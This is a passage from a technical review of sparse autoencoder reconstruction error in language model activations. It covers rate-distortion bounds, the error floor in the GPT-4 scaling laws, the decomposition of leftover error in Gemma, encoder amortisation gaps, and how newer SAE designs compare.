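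The classical method for computing R(D), the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, needs a known distribution over a finite list of values. Continuous data must first be discretized on a grid, which is impractical beyond two or three dimensions. Newer methods use neural networks and need only samples.

Upper bounds are easier to get than lower bounds, because any code provides one. In *Towards Empirical Sandwich Bounds on the Rate-Distortion Function*, Yang and Mandt (2021) train a variational autoencoder, a network that produces random codes and is trained with a penalty on the information in them. Each trained network gives one point on or above the true rate-distortion curve. On a 1,000-dimensional Gaussian, the method recovered the known curve exactly. These points describe codes for long blocks of items. Coding items one at a time adds only about log₂(R + 1) bits plus a constant, where R is the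 rate in bits. At a rate of 400 bits, that is about 9 bits plus the constant.

In *Neural Estimation of the Rate-Distortion Function With Applications to Operational Source Coding*, Lei, Hassani and Saeedi Bidokhti (2022) train a network to generate random candidate reconstructions and estimate how rarely one lands close to a given data point. At a rate of R bits, this happens roughly once in 2^R draws, so the method needs at least that many draws to be accurate. The 40,000 draws they use for small images are enough for rates up to about 15 bits, but the codes for activations in the examples above use hundreds of bits.

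Proving a lower bound requires showing that no possible code can beat it. Yang and Mandt turn this into a maximisation problem, but each step requires finding the worst case over all possible reconstructions. They estimate this worst case from a limited number of samples, which makes the bound too low. On Gaussian data the bound was already loose at 16 dimensions, and the number of samples needed to tighten it seemed to grow exponentially with dimension.

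The method does much better on data with a low intrinsic dimension, meaning they vary locally in only a few independent directions. A two-dimensional source placed inside a space of up to 1,000 dimensions gave tight bounds with only 2,048 samples per estimate. Yang and Mandt also tested artificial images of dogs, each made of 49,152 numbers but controlled by four. At one low level of error, they bounded R(D) between about 6 and 12 bits per image. For natural photographs, they report only an upper bound.

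A more basic obstacle is sample size. Lei and colleagues cite a proof that, without assumptions about the distribution, M samples can't establish with high confidence a lower bound on mutual information much above log₂ M bits. The intuition is that the distribution might contain only those M samples, in which case a lookup table could encode each one in log₂ M bits. For a billion activations, that is about 30 bits. Proving that activations need hundreds of bits would take either an astronomical number of samples or some assumption about their structure.

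No one appears to have published a sample-based estimate of R(D) for language model activations. *Polynomial Context-Truncation Sensitivity in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) analytically derives a minimum rate for reconstructing a layer's attention output. The closest measurements come from *Understanding Rate-Distortion Performance in Distributed Transformer Inference*, in which de Andrade, Harell and Bajić (2026) trained neural compressors on the activations of GPT-2 small. They report rates that their compressors achieved, which are only upper bounds on the limit, and they measure distortion by perplexity instead of squared error.

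They also found that deeper layers took more bits for the same perplexity. In theory this should not happen, because a receiver who has the model can compute a deeper layer from a shallower one, so the deeper layer's exact activations cannot need more bits. Part of their explanation is that a Gaussian upper bound on the rate of compressors like theirs rises with depth. This bound is set by the product of the covariance eigenvalues, which grows with depth in GPT-2 small and in Pythia 160M, another small language model.

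## The error floor in the GPT-4 scaling law and what the leftover error contains

No one has proved a useful lower bound on a dictionary's error for real activations. The nearest substitute is an estimate made by training dictionaries of many sizes and extrapolating. Gao and colleagues did this for GPT-4 and found that the error follows a curve that levels off above zero. The floor is between 9% and 20% of the error from always predicting the mean activation, depending on which of their fits is used.

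### The training runs behind the fits

Gao and colleagues took activations from five-sixths of the way through GPT-4, using 64-token passages. Their TopK encoder let them vary the width n while holding k at exactly 32, 64, 128, 256 or 512.

Wide dictionaries tend to accumulate dead entries, which stop activating during training and contribute nothing. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of the entries died in some of the researchers' runs. That many dead entries would be enough to make the error stop falling with width, so the researchers initialized each entry's encoder weights in the same direction as its decoder weights and added a small loss term that trains dead entries to reconstruct what the live ones miss. In their largest dictionary, with 16 million entries, only 7% were dead.

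They then fitted two kinds of law. The first describes the lowest error reached at each compute budget, whether or not training had converged. The second uses dictionaries trained until their error stopped improving, which shows the best their method can do at a given width. On GPT-4, the number of tokens this takes grows roughly as n^0.65, where n is the width. A dictionary ten times as wide therefore needs about 4.5 times as many tokens and, since each token also takes more compute, about 45 times the compute. They lacked the compute to train the 16-million-entry dictionary to convergence, so they left it out of the second kind of fit, which mostly covers widths in the tens and hundreds of thousands.

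### How slowly the compute law approaches its floor

The compute law is

L(C) = 0.09 + 0.056 C^(−0.084),

where C is the compute spent on training the SAE, as a fraction of the compute used to train GPT-4. The constant 0.09 is the floor, and the second term is the part of the error that more compute can remove.

The second term shrinks slowly because its exponent is small. Halving the term takes 2^(1/0.084), or about 3,800, times as much compute. At C = 10⁻⁵, towards the upper end of the plotted range, the law gives an error of 0.24. An SAE trained with as much compute as GPT-4 itself would still have an error of 0.146. Reaching 0.10 would take about 800 million times GPT-4's training compute.

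The floor of 0.09 is far below the measured errors, and the evidence for it is a slight bend in the curve. Between C = 10⁻⁹ and C = 10⁻⁷, the law falls from 0.409 to 0.307. Without a floor, the error would fall by the same factor over the next two powers of ten and reach 0.230, whereas the law with a floor gives 0.237. Gao and colleagues report that adding the constant made their fits substantially better, but a difference of 0.007 is weak evidence for a constant of 0.09, and their smallest models did not follow the trend.

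### The joint law for width and sparsity

For dictionaries trained to convergence, the error depends on both n and k:

L(n, k) = A(k) n^(−a(k)) + B(k).

With the published coefficients, the three functions are approximately

A(k) = 0.61 k^0.26, a(k) = 0.017 + 0.042 ln k, B(k) = 0.27 k^(−0.085).

The first term is the part of the error that a wider dictionary can remove. A(k) sets its size, and the exponent a(k) sets how fast it falls with width. a(k) rises with k, so extra width helps more when more entries are active. The exponent in the proven bound for white noise, 2k/(d − k), also rises with k.

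B(k) is the error that the law predicts would remain at unlimited width if only k entries could be active. It falls slowly as k rises, by about 6% each time k doubles. The next table shows B(k) calculated for three values of k.

| Active entries (k) | Width exponent a(k) | Fitted floor B(k) | Error at 100,000 entries | Width at which the error is 10% above the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.43 | 340 billion |
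| 128 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.35 | 2.7 billion |
| 512 | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 160 million |

At 100,000 entries, the floor already makes up about half of the predicted error.

These floors are higher than the compute law's floor of 0.09. B(k) is at least 0.157 for every k in the fit, and it would fall to 0.09 only at a k of several hundred thousand, more than the number of dimensions. The two laws describe different sets of runs, but a dictionary trained with unlimited compute should not have a lower floor than one trained to convergence at unlimited width, so at least one of the constants must be substantially wrong.

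The joint law also fails at large k, so Gao and colleagues restrict it to small k. A dictionary with as many active entries as dimensions can reconstruct every activation, yet the formula gives an error floor of 0.12 at k = 10,000. On GPT-2 small, whose activations have 768 dimensions, the trends were already breaking down at k = 512. The error there depended much less on width, and many entries were active on a large share of tokens, more like principal components than sparse concepts.

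They also trained dictionaries on a series of increasingly large models that share GPT-4's design. At k = 32, larger models needed wider dictionaries to reach the same error, and the error fell more slowly with width. In the white-noise formula, the error also falls more slowly with width when d grows and k stays fixed, because the exponent shrinks.

### Why a fitted floor is not a lower bound

B(k) cannot literally be the error at infinite width, because k = 1 is then enough for perfect reconstruction. Gao and colleagues note that their TopK autoencoders at that width would be optimal before any training. They therefore did not expect a floor at first, but added one because it improved the fit to the data.

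A curve with no floor can easily look as if it has one. Suppose the error is the sum of two parts, one falling quickly with width and the other slowly:

E(n) = 3 n^(−0.26) + 0.3 n^(−0.04).

This goes to zero as n grows. But between 10,000 and one million entries, a single power law plus a constant of 0.13 matches it to within 0.001. Someone who measured only those widths would report a floor of 0.13, even though the true error drops below 0.13 at about 6 billion entries.

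A fitted floor also depends on how the dictionaries were made, unlike the proven bound for white noise. The GPT-4 fits describe what one kind of encoder and one training procedure achieve, so a better encoder or a better way of learning the dictionary could lower the constant. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) likewise treats the constant as a description of the fitted law, not as a proven irreducible error for all methods.

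Most layers have too little data even to estimate the error floor, because a power law fitted to dictionaries of only two widths leaves the floor undetermined. In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) could fit a floor only at the few layers of Google's Gemma 2 models that have public dictionaries in three or more widths.

### Unstructured noise as an explanation

Gao and colleagues don't claim to fully understand the floor. They hypothesize that activations consist of components with varying amounts of structure, and that error falls more slowly with width for the less structured ones. At the extreme, part of each activation could be pure Gaussian noise.

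When SAEs with k = 32 were trained on 768-dimensional Gaussian noise, their error fell with dictionary width n as n^(−0.04). On activations from GPT-2 small, which also have 768 dimensions, it fell roughly as n^(−0.26). Doubling the width therefore removes about 3% of the error on noise and 16% on real activations.

The white-noise bound for the same d and k falls as n^(−0.087), or 6% per doubling. On noise, the trained SAEs improved only about half as fast, so part of the slowness comes from the SAEs rather than the noise. GPT-2's activations gave an exponent three times that of the white-noise bound, which is possible only because the activations have structure that a dictionary can learn.

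A noise component would produce a false floor like the one in the example above, which uses the two exponents Gao and colleagues measured. Over a hundredfold range of widths, an error that falls as n^(−0.04) shrinks by only 17%, so a fit will include most of it in the constant term. Noise could therefore explain the bend, but this doesn't show that GPT-4's activations contain noise, because any component that a dictionary learns slowly enough would have the same effect.

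When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from their 16-million-entry dictionary, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. So either the leftover error contains something GPT-4 uses, or the reconstructions contain something that disrupts its predictions.

### Splitting the leftover error in Gemma

The floor led Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) to study the error vector itself, e = x − x̂, in *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*. Most of their experiments use 3,584-dimensional activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B and dictionaries from Gemma Scope, Google's public collection of JumpReLU dictionaries for the Gemma 2 models. They collected about 247,000 activations, skipping the first 200 tokens of every passage because SAEs reconstruct early tokens more easily.

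For each dictionary, they found the linear map plus offset that best predicts e from x. They call the predicted part of the error linear and the rest nonlinear. To avoid overfitting, they fitted the map on 150,000 activations and scored it on the others.

A linear map can predict some errors because a dictionary can leave out directions. If none of its entries overlap with a direction, the error contains the whole component of x along that direction, and that component is a linear function of x.

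At layer 20, the linear map explained between 30% and 72% of the variance of the error vector, depending on the dictionary. Shi and colleagues give a wider range, 15% to 72%, across all the public dictionaries that Engels and colleagues tested. These percentages are averages that weight every coordinate equally, regardless of its variance, so they only approximate shares of the total error. A linear function of x predicted the squared length of the error even better, explaining 86% to 95% of its variance at layer 20.

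At a fixed k, the linear part of the error shrinks as the dictionary gets wider. In the middle layers, the nonlinear part remains a nearly constant share of the activations' variance, and only a higher k reduces it. In other layers, the nonlinear part falls somewhat with width.

Engels and colleagues also fitted a power law with a floor to the total error at about 60 active entries. Shi and colleagues give it as

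0.186 + 2.708 n^(−0.317),

as a share of the variance. This is very close to the 0.189 that the GPT-4 law gives for k = 60, though the models, encoders and normalisations differ, so the agreement may be a coincidence. The formula gives an error of 0.31 for 16,384 entries and 0.25 for 131,072.

With 16,384 dictionary entries, the linear and nonlinear parts of the error were about equal, which puts the nonlinear part at roughly 0.155 of the variance. If the nonlinear part stays at that level as the dictionary widens, it would make up most of the fitted floor of 0.186. The remaining 0.03, approximately, would be linear error that widening the dictionary does not remove.

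Wider dictionaries also tend to fail on the same tokens as narrower ones. The size of a small SAE's error on a token, multiplied by a constant, predicts the size of a larger SAE's error on that token well. In Engels and colleagues' plots of individual tokens, the linear error shrank as width increased, while the nonlinear error mostly stayed the same.

### How well the split identifies causes

Engels and colleagues suggest that the error has three parts. The first is concepts for which the dictionary has no entry yet. The second is a dense component of the activations, meaning anything that is not a sparse sum of directions, such as noise. The third, which they call introduced error, is what the SAE adds when it uses slightly wrong directions or weights for concepts it has learned. They propose that the linear part of the error is mostly missing concepts and the dense component, and that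 the nonlinear part is mostly introduced error.

They tested this on artificial activations with known answers. They took the reconstructions of a 16,384-entry SAE, which are exact sparse sums of known entries, and passed them through the same SAE again. They removed entries to imitate missing concepts, added Gaussian noise to the input to imitate the dense component, and added noise to the output to imitate introduced error. The estimated dense component correlated at 0.98 with the input noise, and the estimated introduced error correlated at 0.90 with the output noise. The mismatched pairs correlated at only 0.10 and 0.14.

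The method did less well in a second simulation, where the artificial activations were sparse sums of 100,000 random directions in 4,000 dimensions, with about 100 active at once. There was no noise, so missing directions were the only source of error, but the linear map still could not recover all of it, and the unrecovered part changed with the number of missing directions. When that many directions overlap, a linear map cannot separate the missing ones from the learned ones, so the method counts some missing directions as nonlinear error. Engels and colleagues argue that random directions are a poor imitation of real ones, and other work supports this, but no one knows how closely Gemma's undiscovered directions resemble the ones its SAEs have found.

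Noise can also end up in either the linear or the nonlinear part. If the noise lies in directions where the activations otherwise vary little, a linear map can pick it out. If its covariance is proportional to that of the rest of the activation and it makes up 15% of the variance, the best linear map explains only 15% of the noise, and the other 85% counts as nonlinear. So a large nonlinear part rules out only noise in directions where the rest of the activation varies little.

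### Four tests of the nonlinear part

Engels and colleagues ran four tests of whether the nonlinear part differs in kind from the linear part.

They first tested whether the nonlinear error looks like a sum of sparse concepts. Suppose a vector is a sum of two perpendicular unit directions, where the first has weight 2 when active and the second has weight 3. Its squared length is 4, 9 or 13, depending on which directions are active. The dot product of the vector with (2, 3) gives the same numbers, so the squared length is a linear function of the vector. This remains approximately true for sums of many nearly perpendicular directions, as long as each direction's weight does not vary too much. A linear function predicted the squared length of Gemma's activations almost perfectly, but it was notably less accurate for the nonlinear error. This suggests that the nonlinear error contains a smaller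 proportion of undiscovered concepts.

In another test, they trained a new SAE on each part of the error from the 16,384-entry dictionary. The SAE for the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear part. They then had a language model describe 1,000 entries from each SAE and predict from the descriptions where the entries would be active. Its predictions scored about five percentage points higher for entries from the linear part. Both differences are in the expected direction, but neither is large. An SAE could still explain about 41% of the nonlinear part, so that part is not pure noise, or at least not the kind of noise that SAEs explain poorly.

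If the nonlinear error is the part that persists at larger widths, its size on a given token should help predict a larger SAE's error on that token. Adding it to the prediction helped only slightly, reducing the unexplained variance in the larger SAE's errors by up to 5%.

In the last test, Engels and colleagues replaced Gemma's activations with the SAE's reconstruction plus one of the two parts of the error, and measured how much of the lost accuracy in predicting text came back. Each part restored accuracy roughly in proportion to its size, though the linear part perhaps restored a little more than its share. Leaving out the nonlinear error therefore makes Gemma's predictions worse. This could be because the nonlinear error contains information that Gemma uses, or because it merely cancels distortions that the SAE has introduced. A reader commenting on the forum post *What is the functional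 role of SAE errors* raises this question about similar experiments on the smaller Gemma 2 2B, and suggests repeating them separately for the two parts.

### Two attempts to reduce it

If the nonlinear error comes from the SAE, a better SAE should have less of it. One plausible source is the encoder, which selects the active entries in a single step and may select poor ones. Engels and colleagues kept the dictionaries fixed and replaced the encoder with gradient pursuit, a greedy search that builds the set of active entries separately for each activation. It used the same number of entries as the original encoder.

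The total error fell by 3% to 5%, but the nonlinear part hardly changed. Poor choices by the encoder therefore seem to explain little of the nonlinear part, although a greedy search does not always find the best set of entries. If the nonlinear part is introduced error, most of it must come from the dictionary's entries or from the limit on how many can be active.

Their other attempt used information from earlier in the model. The activation at layer 20 is the sum of the previous layer's activation, the attention output and the output of a small feed-forward network. Public SAEs exist for all three, and linear predictions from their reconstructions explained 6% to 10% of the total error at layer 20 and 4% to 14% of the nonlinear part.

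This is a larger reduction than gradient pursuit achieved, but the combined description uses more active entries than the layer 20 SAE alone, because each earlier reconstruction adds its own. Someone tracing a computation through several layers already has these entries, so the improvement requires no additional ones. For a single activation, though, the result doesn't show that any dictionary could do better with the same k.

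### What could produce the constant part

The evidence is strongest for the linear error, which is the part that is not constant. It shrinks as dictionaries widen, yields slightly more interpretable entries, and behaves as missing concepts should. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) adds to this evidence with dictionaries for Gemma 2 9B trained only on clinical text. They left a smaller error than the general-purpose Gemma Scope dictionaries, and a larger share of it was nonlinear. A dictionary limited to one subject has room for more of that subject's concepts, so its error should contain fewer missing concepts.

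Two simpler causes of error appear to be minor. The first is shrinkage. Gemma Scope reconstructions are about 10% shorter than the activations, but stretching them would remove little error, since a uniform 10% shortfall leaves a squared error of only 1% of the squared length. Engels and colleagues also checked that their linear map was not merely undoing this shrinkage. If it were, the cosine similarity between its predictions and x would be near 1, but it was about 0.5. The second is a single direction of very high variance that takes up the SAE's capacity. When Delisle and Tan routed that direction around the SAE, the error in everything else fell by 34% in Qwen-2.5-7B, but by less than 5% in the other models they tested.

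Gao and colleagues' hypothesis that noise accounts for the constant part of the error is still possible but now looks somewhat less likely. In the more realistic simulation, noise in the activations appeared mainly as linear error, and in Gemma the linear error that remains at large widths seems to be only about 3% of the variance. Noise could account for more than that only if it shares its directions with the rest of the activation.

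Introduced error fits the finding that the nonlinear part depends on k and hardly on n, but Engels and colleagues stress that their tests are approximate and that the size of each component is uncertain. A third possibility is that activations lie on curved surfaces, which flat sums of a few directions approximate poorly. Zaher and colleagues argue for this view, and *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) explores it with a theoretical model. Shi and colleagues point out that curvature alone would not produce a true floor, because a wider dictionary can cover a curved surface with more and smaller flat pieces.

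## How much error comes from the encoder and how far newer designs have moved the frontier

Some of an SAE's error comes from its dictionary and some from its encoder, which may pick the wrong entries or give them the wrong weights. The extra error from the encoder is the encoder gap, which many papers call the amortisation gap because an SAE trains one encoder for all activations instead of searching for the best code for each one.

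On Gemma 2 9B, replacing the encoder with gradient pursuit removed only 3% to 5% of the error. This suggests that the encoder causes little of the error when the dictionary is fixed, but training had fitted that dictionary to its one-step encoder, and training with a better encoder might have produced a better dictionary.

### Why one step is not enough

O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2025) proved in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* that the usual kind of encoder cannot find the best code for every activation. They assume that each activation is an exact sum of at most K of the n dictionary entries, with K at least 2 and n larger than the dimension d, and that different sparse codes always produce different activations. Under these assumptions, a search over all sparse codes would find the right one and leave no error.

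An encoder that multiplies the activation by a matrix and applies ReLU cannot recover every code correctly if the dictionary has more entries (n) than the activation has dimensions (d). Suppose it could. When only entry 1 is active, with weight 1, the matrix must produce 1 in position 1 and zero or a negative number in position 2. When only entry 2 is active, the reverse holds. When both are active, their outputs add, so position 2 contains 1 plus whatever entry 1 contributes there. The correct value is exactly 1, so entry 1 must contribute zero. The same reasoning applies to every pair of entries, so the decoder followed by the encoder matrix must act as the n × n identity matrix, which has rank n. But the activation between them has only d dimensions, so the rank can be at most d, which is less than n.

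This argument also applies to TopK and JumpReLU, since they too leave the values they keep unchanged. *AbsTopK* (2025) shows that each of the three encoders amounts to one step of an iterative sparse coding algorithm that normally takes many.

The theorem doesn't give the average size of the gap, but the earlier example of 24,576 random directions in 768 dimensions, with 32 active, gives a rough idea. If the encoder measures each entry by its dot product with the activation, the other active entries shift an active entry's reading by about √(31/768), or 0.20 of a typical weight. Inactive entries get false readings of about the same size, and with more than 24,000 of them, the largest is about 0.8 of a typical weight. The encoder can select that inactive entry over an active one with a smaller weight.

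In principle, a nonlinear search can recover the active concepts from far fewer dimensions than a linear readout needs. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) considers a million concepts with 100 active at once. Ignoring constant factors, the search needs about 920 dimensions and the linear readout needs about 20,000. A typical language model has about 4,000, which falls between the two.

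### Matching pursuit on a small example

Matching pursuit is a greedy search that picks one entry at a time. Suppose a dictionary contains

a = (1, 0, 0), b = (0.8, 0.6, 0) and c = (0, 0, 1),

and the activation is x = (3, 0, 2), which is exactly 3a + 2c. Two entries may be active.

A one-step TopK encoder that uses the dictionary entries as its matrix computes dot products of 3 for a, 2.4 for b and 2 for c. It keeps a and b and reconstructs 3a + 2.4b = (4.92, 1.44, 0), with a squared error of 9.76. Using a alone would have left an error of 4, so adding b made the reconstruction worse. The encoder selected b because b overlaps with a, and the reconstruction includes the shared part twice.

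Matching pursuit also starts with a, which has the largest dot product, and gives it weight 3. It then subtracts 3a from x, leaving a residual of (0, 0, 2). The dot products with this residual are 0 for a and b, and 2 for c. Matching pursuit therefore picks c with weight 2, and the error is zero.

A trained encoder could avoid this mistake, because its matrix doesn't have to match the dictionary and a linear map can tell apart three independent entries in three dimensions. The theorem rules this out when there are more entries than dimensions.

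*From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) builds matching pursuit into an SAE and trains the dictionary together with the search. After each step the residual is perpendicular to the entry just chosen, so the error never rises. The residual may not be perpendicular to entries chosen earlier, so orthogonal matching pursuit refits all the weights at every step. *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026) gives the same reason for preferring matching pursuit to TopK, and names its complexity as the main drawback. A direct implementation compares the residual with the whole dictionary once per active entry, so k = 32 takes about 32 times as much encoding work. The search can also go wrong, for instance if the first entry it picks lies between two true directions.

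### Experiments with a known dictionary

Researchers can measure the encoder and the dictionary separately on artificial data. O'Neill and colleagues generated 8-dimensional activations from 16 known directions, with three active at a time. They scored each method by the correlation between the weights it recovered and the true weights, where 1 is perfect.

One experiment trained the encoders directly on the true weights, so no dictionary was involved. An encoder with one hidden layer of 1,024 units scored about 0.1 higher than the SAE's one-step encoder, and the gap grew with 1,000 directions in 200 dimensions and 20 active. Another experiment fixed the true dictionary and trained only the encoders. The encoders with a hidden layer scored nearly 10% higher than the SAE, and optimising the SAE's code further for each activation did best.

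When the methods also had to learn the dictionary, sparse coding, which optimises every code iteratively, recovered the weights over 10% better than the others. The dictionaries learned with sparse coding or a hidden layer were also about 10% closer to the true dictionary than the SAE's. So a poor encoder can add error beyond its own encoding errors, by producing a worse dictionary during training.

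Barin-Pacela and colleagues reached what at first looks like the opposite conclusion, that the dictionary is the bottleneck. They trained several kinds of SAE on artificial activations, kept the dictionaries, and replaced the encoders with FISTA, an iterative algorithm that solves for each code separately. Recovery hardly improved, because many of the learned dictionary entries pointed in the wrong directions. With the true dictionary, the same algorithm recovered the weights almost perfectly.

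The two results are compatible because better search helped most clearly in O'Neill and colleagues' experiments when the dictionary was right, and no search can correct wrong directions in the dictionary. Swapping the encoder after training, as in the Gemma experiment, therefore underestimates the error the encoder causes. However, both papers mainly measure recovery of the true weights, and a dictionary can reconstruct activations fairly well without containing the true directions.

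### The gain on GPT-2 and its cost

O'Neill and colleagues then trained three methods on activations from layer 9 of GPT-2 small, each with a dictionary of 16,896 entries and on 406 million tokens of text.

The ordinary SAE had a normalised error of 0.061 with an average of 35.7 active entries. Adding a hidden layer of 8,448 units to the encoder reduced the error by 10%, to 0.055, and the active entries by 13%, to 31.1, even though 22% of the dictionary was dead, compared with 11% for the SAE. The iterative coder had a higher error, 0.070, but used only about 18.6 entries, not counting weights below 0.00001. We can't tell from these numbers alone whether it improves on the SAE's frontier, and O'Neill and colleagues say they had not tuned it for data of this size.

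By the paper's formulas, encoding and decoding one of these activations takes about 52 million arithmetic operations with the SAE. The hidden layer takes about 325 million, about six times as many as the SAE, and a hundred steps of iterative optimisation take about 5 billion, about a hundred times as many as the SAE.

The SAE in this comparison used ReLU and an L1 penalty, so part of the 10% may be error that TopK or JumpReLU would have removed more efficiently.

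### From ReLU to trained activation functions

Most newer SAE designs keep the one-step encoder and change the rule for choosing active entries. Besides TopK and JumpReLU, *ScopeSAE* (2026) covers the Gated SAE, which reduces the L1 penalty's shrinkage by calculating separately which entries are active and how large their weights should be. BatchTopK keeps the largest weights across a whole batch of activations, so each activation has k active entries only on average. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) counts BatchTopK and JumpReLU as the state of the art.

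Comparisons between these designs are easy to get wrong. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) notes that JumpReLU's sparsity penalty doesn't let researchers set k directly, and that the original JumpReLU evaluation compared SAEs with significantly different sparsity.

In *Rational Sparse Autoencoder*, Yin, Townsend and colleagues (2026) made a cleaner comparison by starting from SAEs that others had released, many from the public benchmark SAEBench. They replaced the fixed activation function with a trainable ratio of two polynomials, which adds only 20 parameters to the SAE, and then fine-tuned the whole SAE while holding k at its original value.

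For layer 8 of Pythia-160m with 4,096 dictionary entries, fine-tuning a ReLU SAE with a learnable activation function reduced its error by 35% at about 122 active entries. The same fine-tuning with the function frozen reduced the error by only 2%, so almost all of the gain came from learning the function. The learned function had a jump near zero, much like JumpReLU's, so most of the gain came from bringing the ReLU SAE closer to existing designs. At 40 active entries, the learned function cut the ReLU error by 25% and closed about 80% of the gap to TopK, which puts TopK's error roughly 30% below ReLU's.

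The gains were much smaller when starting from better designs, at 2% for JumpReLU and 5% for TopK with about 160 active entries. The TopK gain rose with k, from 0.6% at 20 active entries to 13% at 640. Yin and colleagues note that the amount of error removed is roughly constant, so the percentage rises because denser codes leave less error. On GPT-2 small, the gain over a TopK SAE was 9% at k = 32, but extra training may explain some of it because the frozen-function test was on Pythia.

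Choosing between TopK and BatchTopK seems to make no difference to the error. Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, trained both on layer 15 of Llama-3.1 8B with about 32,000 entries and k = 32. TopK explained 68.07% of the variance and BatchTopK 68.03%. JumpReLU explained 76.3%, but with about 100 active entries. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* reports that a design that carries information over from earlier tokens reconstructs only as well as standard SAEs when all are allowed the same number of entries per token.

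For their large release of Qwen3 dictionaries, He and colleagues chose JumpReLU because earlier work had found it slightly better than Gated and TopK SAEs. Raising the target from 80 to 160 active entries had little effect on the variance explained but improved Qwen's predictions when the reconstructions replaced its activations.

### Counting blocks instead of entries

In block-sparse designs, entries switch on in small fixed blocks, and k counts blocks instead of single entries. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) describes a version whose encoder keeps the k blocks with the largest total weight and allows every entry in them to be active. One block could then represent a whole circle of colours, which would take several separate entries in an ordinary SAE.

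If sparsity is measured only by the number of active blocks, k, larger blocks always look better, and a single block spanning the whole space would reconstruct everything at k = 1. *Structuring Sparsity* acknowledges that reconstruction alone favours large blocks, and *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) adds a penalty that discourages blocks from using more dimensions than they need.

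A fair comparison has to match the number of weights or the number of bits. With 32 active weights from 4,096 entries in 768 dimensions, the error bound by Fletcher and colleagues for white noise is 0.51 if the entries are chosen individually and 0.74 if they come in blocks of four, because blocks allow far fewer combinations. At equal numbers of weights, blocks can therefore lower the error only if the activations have a matching structure. However, blocks take fewer bits to identify, as in the earlier example.

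*Corrected Block Sparse Spectral Optimization* (Solari, 2026) uses a different kind of block sparsity, so its result doesn't bear on this frontier. The sparsity is in how each component is built and doesn't limit how many components describe an activation. The paper reports components for GPT-2 small that reconstruct as well as ordinary principal components, while an SAE of the same width loses about eight percentage points of variance explained.

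### How many different activations training needs

An SAE can also fail to learn a concept because its training data contain too few examples of it. If a concept appears in one activation out of ten million, a sample of 20 million activations will miss it about 14% of the time. Training repeatedly on the same sample can't supply the missing concept.

Koriagin and colleagues measured how many distinct activations an SAE needs by varying that number while keeping the total number of training steps fixed. They trained 96 BatchTopK SAEs on Llama-3.1 8B at k = 32. With 1.28 billion activations processed in total, a dictionary of about 16,000 entries needed 20 to 40 million distinct ones to come within half a percentage point of its best variance explained. This number doubled each time the width doubled, reaching 160 to 320 million for 128,000 entries, or roughly 1,200 to 2,500 per entry. If the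 same ratio held for a 16-million-entry dictionary like the one for GPT-4, it would need at least 20 billion distinct activations.

They summarise the results in a scaling law for the share of variance explained:

0.760 − 0.328 n^(−0.486) − 0.440 N^(−0.477).

The coefficients match the measurements if n is the dictionary width in thousands and N is the effective number of activations in millions. Repeated activations add less to N than new ones, and they add even less when the dictionary is wider. For a dictionary with 128,000 entries, eight passes over 160 million activations count as about 910 million new ones.

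The fitted ceiling of 0.760 corresponds to an error floor of 0.24, somewhat above the GPT-4 law's 0.20 for the same k. The best SAE in the study had an error of 0.28. The true ceiling could be higher than 0.760, because the fit underestimates how much width helped at the largest budget. It predicts gains of 2.4, 1.7 and 1.2 percentage points for three successive doublings of width, but the measured gains were 2.8, 2.2 and 1.7.

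### Whether the gains are shrinking

The next table lists the gains measured at a nearly fixed k. The error units differ between models, so only the percentages are comparable.

| Change | Model and width | Active entries | Error before and after | Reduction | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU to TopK | Pythia-160m, 4,096 | 40 | – | about 30% | inferred from Yin and colleagues |
| JumpReLU to trained function | Pythia-160m, 4,096 | 155 | 1.34 → 1.31 | 2% | Yin and colleagues |
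| TopK to trained function | Pythia-160m, 4,096 | 160 | 1.30 → 1.24 | 5% | Yin and colleagues |
| JumpReLU to trained function | Gemma 2 2B, 16,384 | 712 | 0.468 → 0.464 | 1% | Yin and colleagues |
| TopK to BatchTopK | Llama-3.1 8B, 32,000 | 32 | 0.319 → 0.320 | none | Koriagin and colleagues |
| Hidden layer in a ReLU encoder | GPT-2 small, 16,896 | 36 → 31 | 0.061 → 0.055 | 10% | O'Neill and colleagues |
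| Width 16,000 to 32,000 | Llama-3.1 8B | 32 | 0.347 → 0.319 | 8% | Koriagin and colleagues |
| Width 32,000 to 64,000 | Llama-3.1 8B | 32 | 0.319 → 0.297 | 7% | Koriagin and colleagues |
| Width 64,000 to 128,000 | Llama-3.1 8B | 32 | 0.297 → 0.280 | 6% | Koriagin and colleagues |

Gains from new one-step encoders have become smaller. Eliminating the shrinkage caused by the L1 penalty removed about 30% of the error, while later changes to the activation function have mostly removed 5% or less at the sparsities people use. Doubling the dictionary's width now reduces error more than changing the activation function does, although each doubling helps a little less than the one before.

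This flattening does not show that SAEs are near the lowest possible error. The designs in the table share many features, including gradient training and, in all but one case, a one-step encoder, so they could all have stopped improving for the same reason. Too little training can also flatten a curve. When Koriagin and colleagues trained on 128 million activations in total, going from 32,000 to 64,000 entries added 0.4 percentage points of variance explained, compared with 2.2 points when they used ten times as much training.

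He et al. found a case where the training must be at fault. Their 65K-entry dictionary explained unusually little variance in the attention output of Qwen3-1.7B's layer 2, a dip they did not report for their 16K-entry dictionary. A wider dictionary can include every entry of a narrower one, so its lowest possible error cannot be higher.

Different methods can level off at similar performance while still far from the best possible result. On Barin-Pacela and colleagues' artificial data with 5,000 concepts, SAEs and a classical dictionary learning method recovered the true weights similarly poorly, even though the true dictionary would have reconstructed every activation exactly.

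## Intrinsic dimension and curvature across 844 Gemma dictionaries

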